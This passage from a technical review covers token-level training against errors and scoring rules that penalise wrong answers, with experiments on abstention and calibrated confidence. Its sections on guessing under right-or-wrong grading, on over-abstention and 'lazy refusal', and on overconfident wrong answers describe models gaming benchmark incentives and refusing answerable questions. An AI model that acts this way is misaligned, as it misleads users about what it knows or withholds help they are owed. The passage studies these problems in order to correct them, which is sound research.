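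Unlikelihood training doesn't specify which tokens should gain the probability that a marked token loses. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) proposed a fixed target for the whole distribution, which is the original model's prediction with the marked token's probability set to zero and the others scaled up in proportion. In the medicine-label example, this removes the 2% on "hourly" and raises "daily" from 68% to 69.4% and "twice" from 30% to 30.6%. Where nobody has marked an error, the target is the original model's prediction, so training doesn't push down the correct alternative "twice".

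One test of targeted negative training used a model with 220 million parameters that wrote replies to online comments. An automatic detector found toxic language in 8.2% of the model's replies. Unlikelihood training cut this to 1.7%, but raised the number of stray "??" tokens in the test replies from four to 1,122. One version of targeted negative training cut toxicity to 1.0% with three stray tokens, and its replies stayed much closer to the original model's replies.

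Targeted training gave weaker results on hallucinations, or invented facts, in summaries. Among methods that removed at least three quarters of the hallucinations, it changed the summaries about as much as unlikelihood training did but produced fewer stray tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, removing more than half of the hallucinations this way was difficult. The researchers warn that removing a marked word can make similar unmarked words more common.

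### Tokens that decide the outcome

Annotators mark words that look wrong, but they can miss words that look fine and still make failure more likely. When Microsoft trained its 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, it looked for tokens that changed the chance of success (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). A program takes a solution to a problem with a known answer and samples many new endings from different points in it. The share of endings that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success at each point. If this chance changes sharply over a stretch of text, the program splits the stretch in half and repeats the test until it isolates a single token.

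Microsoft calls a token pivotal if it greatly changes the chance that a solution will succeed. A token that raises the chance becomes the chosen output in a DPO pair, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected output, with the preceding text as the prompt. Each output is one token long, so training doesn't directly reward or penalize the other tokens in the solution.

The report gives an example of a correct solution that contains a harmful token with a probability of only 12%. Ordinary DPO with this solution as the chosen answer would strongly reinforce that token. Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods were valid, so an annotator could not have marked either as an error, but one led the model to the right answer more reliably.

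| Training | GPQA (science) | MATH | ArenaHard (judged by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 |
| Then DPO on pivotal tokens | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 |
| Then DPO on whole answers | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 |
| Then both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 |

Training on pivotal tokens helped more on the reasoning tests, while training on whole answers helped more on the test that uses a judge. The comparison is loose because the pivotal-token training used about 250,000 pairs and the whole-answer training used about 850,000.

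In principle, the search could find tokens that lead to severe errors if it scored harm instead of checking correctness. However, it is poorly suited to rare errors. Microsoft kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare outside that range. This filter would exclude a question that the model gets wrong once in 1,000 attempts.

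### Rewrites, balanced rewards and probes

More recent work also uses the marks to guide corrections. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in 277 answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and each rewrite produced a preference pair that differed by a single edit. Human judges compared the trained models, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. Training on ordinary comparisons of two answers gave a rating of 1,465, training on pairs of original and fully rewritten answers gave 1,612, and training on the single edits gave 1,634. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from the better answers that the marks made possible,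 and little from isolating each edit. DPO sometimes failed completely on the single-edit pairs, and APO-down worked best, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training on similar pairs can lower the probability of both answers.

*BALTO* uses reinforcement learning but changes how credit is divided among tokens. A language model checks each factual claim in an answer against a source document and picks out the tokens responsible for any error. In the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it might pick out only "11.4%". Each wrong token gets −1, and the tokens in correct claims split a positive reward equal in size to the total penalty. If an answer has 3 wrong tokens and 60 tokens in correct claims, each of the 60 gets +0.05. Li and colleagues argue that penalties alone teach a model to write less, while a fixed reward for every correct token teaches it to pad its answers.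 Across two models and three benchmarks, their method scored an average of 3.1 points higher on faithfulness to the source than the best competing method in each case.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the method's updates are less noisy than those from a reward for the whole answer if the average of 4N² is less than T, where N is the number of wrong tokens and T is the length of the answer. If 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were wrong, as they measured, the condition would hold only for answers shorter than about 325 tokens. Longer answers may still benefit, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

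In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to find claims the model has probably invented. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and further probes reward good corrections. Each rewarded correction costs about a ninetieth as much as it would with a large model that searches the web. The full system reduced hallucinations in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from fewer errors in the trained model's first draft, and the rest depended on corrections made while it was writing.

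### Who marks the words?

Marking errors takes people little longer than comparing outputs, because a careful comparison already requires them to find the errors. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, each kind of feedback took about six minutes per question. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two answers, and 455 seconds to compare them and mark the errors in both. But people rarely mark exactly the same words. Agreement on exact spans was negligible in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, and low enough in Wu and colleagues' study that they widened the marks to clauses and sentences. Translators who correct machine output in their normal work also leave a record of which words they changed, though not of how serious each error was. *StalePO* (2026) uses such old corrections for token-level preference training.

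Reinforcement learning needs errors marked in new outputs throughout training, and only an automatic annotator can do this at a reasonable cost. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro mark errors in translations by their own base model, then compared its marks with those of professional translators. Gemini marked 29% of the characters that the translators had marked, but the translators had marked only 14% of the characters that Gemini marked. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 19%. Marking text at random might have been almost as precise, since errors covered 11% to 14% of the tokens in the training translations, though those were not the translations Gemini marked.

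Newer models do better on some data. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, with professional annotators. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for translations from WMT's 2023 competition.

| Marks compared | Two people | Best model and a person | Worst model and a person |
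|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in any error | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Punctuation errors | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

On major errors, the best models agreed with a person almost as well as a second person did, which is encouraging for training aimed at severe errors. But all four models scored zero on non-translations, the most heavily weighted category in MQM, where two people scored 0.17. The result on major errors also may not hold for other texts. Almaghout and colleagues cite the 2025 competition, where the best automatic systems scored 9% to 13% at the character level, compared with 47% for people.

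Training a model to judge tokens helps somewhat. In *MT-RewardTree* (2025), reward models told better tokens from worse ones more accurately when trained on token-level pairs than when trained on pairs of whole translations, but the best was right only 66% of the time. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a detector built to locate hallucinated tokens could supply a reward for each token.

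## What happens when a wrong answer costs more than no answer?

Making a wrong answer less likely does not teach a model a fact it never learned. When the training text does not settle a question, as with many people's birthdays, the best response is often "I don't know". Models frequently guess instead, partly because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

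Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading abstention is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some response must earn the point, and the number of plausible responses is finite, so at least one of them has a nonzero chance of being right. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because some searches will not settle the question.

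"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) examined ten tests used by popular leaderboards. Nine graded responses, or parts of responses, as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades chat responses from 1 to 10. But "I don't know" might still get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

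Such grading can rank models oddly. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions | Points if each wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

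### Choosing the penalty

Now let a wrong answer cost L points and "I don't know" score 0. An answer with a probability c of being right earns, on average,

c − (1 − c) × L

This is positive only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
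| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The first version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer also rewards a model for answering only when its confidence exceeds t. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. The penalty of 100 would put the threshold at 99%.

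Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. Without a stated penalty, no single model is best at every penalty level, because a cautious model does well when the penalty is high and a bold one does well when it is low.

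One experiment tested how grading affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers a question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. The table shows results on SimpleQA with and without this check, when the prompt gave no scoring rule. The wrong-answer figures are differences between rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
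|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the instructions told the model to guess, and the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

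### When some wrong answers are worse than others

A threshold treats all wrong answers alike. If their harms differ, the natural extension is to choose the response a with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = Σ P(s) × cost(a, s)

where s runs over the possible truths and P(s) is the model's probability for each. The costs could come from a severity scale.

Suppose someone asks for a lift's maximum load, and the model assigns some probability to 600 kg and the rest to 800 kg. Overstating the limit has a penalty of 100 because the lift could fail. Understating it has a penalty of 5 because people make extra trips, and "I don't know" has a penalty of 4 because someone has to look up the limit. The table gives the expected penalty of each response for three probabilities that the true limit is 600 kg.

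| Response | 600 kg has a probability of 30% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "800 kg" | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| "600 kg" | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

800 kg is the most probable answer in all three cases, but it is the best answer to give only in the last. At 30%, the best response is 600 kg. A confidence threshold cannot produce that response, because it only decides whether to give the most probable answer or none. The model should present 600 kg as a safe limit, since by its estimate the rated load is probably higher.

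The rule depends on small probabilities being accurate. If the true probability of 600 kg is 10% but the model assigns it 1%, the model will answer "800 kg", and the expected penalty will be 10 instead of 4.

### Rewarding abstention

Several papers have used the scoring rule as a training reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. Suppose a group contains wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward would give them all −1, so the model would learn nothing from the group. When abstaining gets 0 instead, the abstentions score above average and become more probable.

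The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions, which Llama-3.1-8B answered without access to documents. For the third row, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
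| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with some "I don't know" answers | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Likelihood training on correct answers eliminated abstention and increased the number of wrong answers. Adding "I don't know" to the training answers brought abstention back, but the model was no better at choosing which questions to answer. The three-level reward led to about as many abstentions as this second method, with far more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, it lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 42.8 points.

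When the model could consult documents, it answered 44.4% of questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the original model. Wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and abstentions rose from 8.2% to 36.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

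### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule long used to grade weather forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, and the average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

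The logarithmic score, the rule behind cross-entropy, would be less safe here because an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right scores lower on average than a deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial task of predicting the next draw from five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence and got nothing right, while the Brier version was right 34.4% of the time. This did not happen on real questions, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

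In the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: right | Six other tests: calibration error |
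|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward made confidence much more accurate but left the share of wrong answers on HotpotQA almost unchanged, at 37.9% compared with 37.0%. The model does not abstain, so the benefit depends on someone using the confidence figure. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The model trained with the new reward also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence. An application that withheld answers with confidence below 50% would have hidden only the second error.

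### One model for many thresholds

Training with a fixed penalty teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a randomly chosen threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model did not learn to follow it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides the difference between each reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation.

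Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions. Abstentions get a reward of 0, and wrong answers get −1 at a threshold of 0.5 or −9 at a threshold of 0.9. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions at both thresholds, so the larger penalty has no effect. Without the division, the values are ±0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and ±4.5 at 0.9.

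Without the division, prompts with high thresholds and huge penalties could dominate training. He et al. therefore multiplied all rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1 during training. At any one threshold, this scales the rewards for right and wrong answers by the same factor, so the best choice stays the same.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The shares of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the approximate averages they report.

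| Threshold in the prompt | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 55% | 26% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 49% | 41% | 10% | 81% |

The model clearly responded to the threshold, but at 0.9 its accuracy was nine points below the level requested. The higher threshold also eliminated almost as many right answers as wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers are harmful. When the prompt set the threshold to zero, the model was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning, so the training barely reduced its ability to answer.

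He and colleagues also show that the reward used by Damani and colleagues is equivalent to averaging a scaled version of the penalty rule over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training with stated confidence therefore has much the same goal as training with prompted thresholds. In their comparison, the prompted threshold gave a better overall score with a 30-billion-parameter model but a worse one with the 4-billion-parameter model.

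### Abstaining too often

A model can avoid every penalty by never answering, and *KARL* (2026) reports that models often learn to do so under fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so updates favour abstaining before the model has found the right answers. Once every response is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. Wei and colleagues used the same rewards without a complete collapse, but their Qwen2.5-7B model abstained on 68.5% of questions when it had no documents. Its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% of questions, and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%.

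In models that search for information, refusing is also easier than a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". It adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question's difficulty, estimated from how often the model answered the question correctly before training with this reward.

### Overconfidence about obscure facts

Models' confidence seems least reliable on obscure facts, which they are also most likely to invent. The confidence-trained model from Damani and colleagues answered only 12.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.06 on the easier TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

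The 4-billion-parameter model from He and colleagues had a similar weakness. Its accuracy never fell short of the requested level on school mathematics, but on a checked version of SimpleQA it fell short by an average of 38 percentage points over ten thresholds. A model that got every answer wrong would have fallen short by 45 points.

Larger models have the same problem at high penalties. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models in their SimpleQA experiment that a wrong answer would lose 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had always answered "I don't know".

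The problem is worst when the penalty for a wrong answer is largest. With a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 99%. If 5% of the answers it gives at that level are wrong, it loses about 4 points per answer on average. None of these experiments measured whether confidence was less reliable for the most harmful errors, so they don't show how well a threshold would prevent those errors.

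### Whose losses count?

A student checking homework and a doctor checking a dose need different confidence thresholds. Each can state one in the prompt, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely do. They suggest that tests without a stated rule could measure whether a model can judge from context how serious an error would be, although assessing different harms is hard.

A single threshold also fits poorly when an answer contains many claims. The experiments above mostly used questions with one short answer that a program or another model could check. In a biography with 50 claims, a useful response might leave out two doubtful dates and hedge a third. Grading the whole biography as right, wrong or abstained would not measure those choices.

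### Have the leaderboards changed?

Developers have a reason to resist penalties for wrong answers, which could lower the headline scores of models that guess. But some have begun to report a penalised score. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

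Other comparisons list wrong answers separately from accuracy, but the figures are easy to misread. The website Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and concludes that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. The two percentages total more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all the questions. If the 86% refers only to the questions that the model did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

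These measures still fall short of what Kalai and colleagues propose. They want established tests such as SWE-bench to state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions and apply it in their main score. Their own version of SimpleQA does this, but as an experiment. It is unclear whether any major benchmark had adopted the rule by late 2026.
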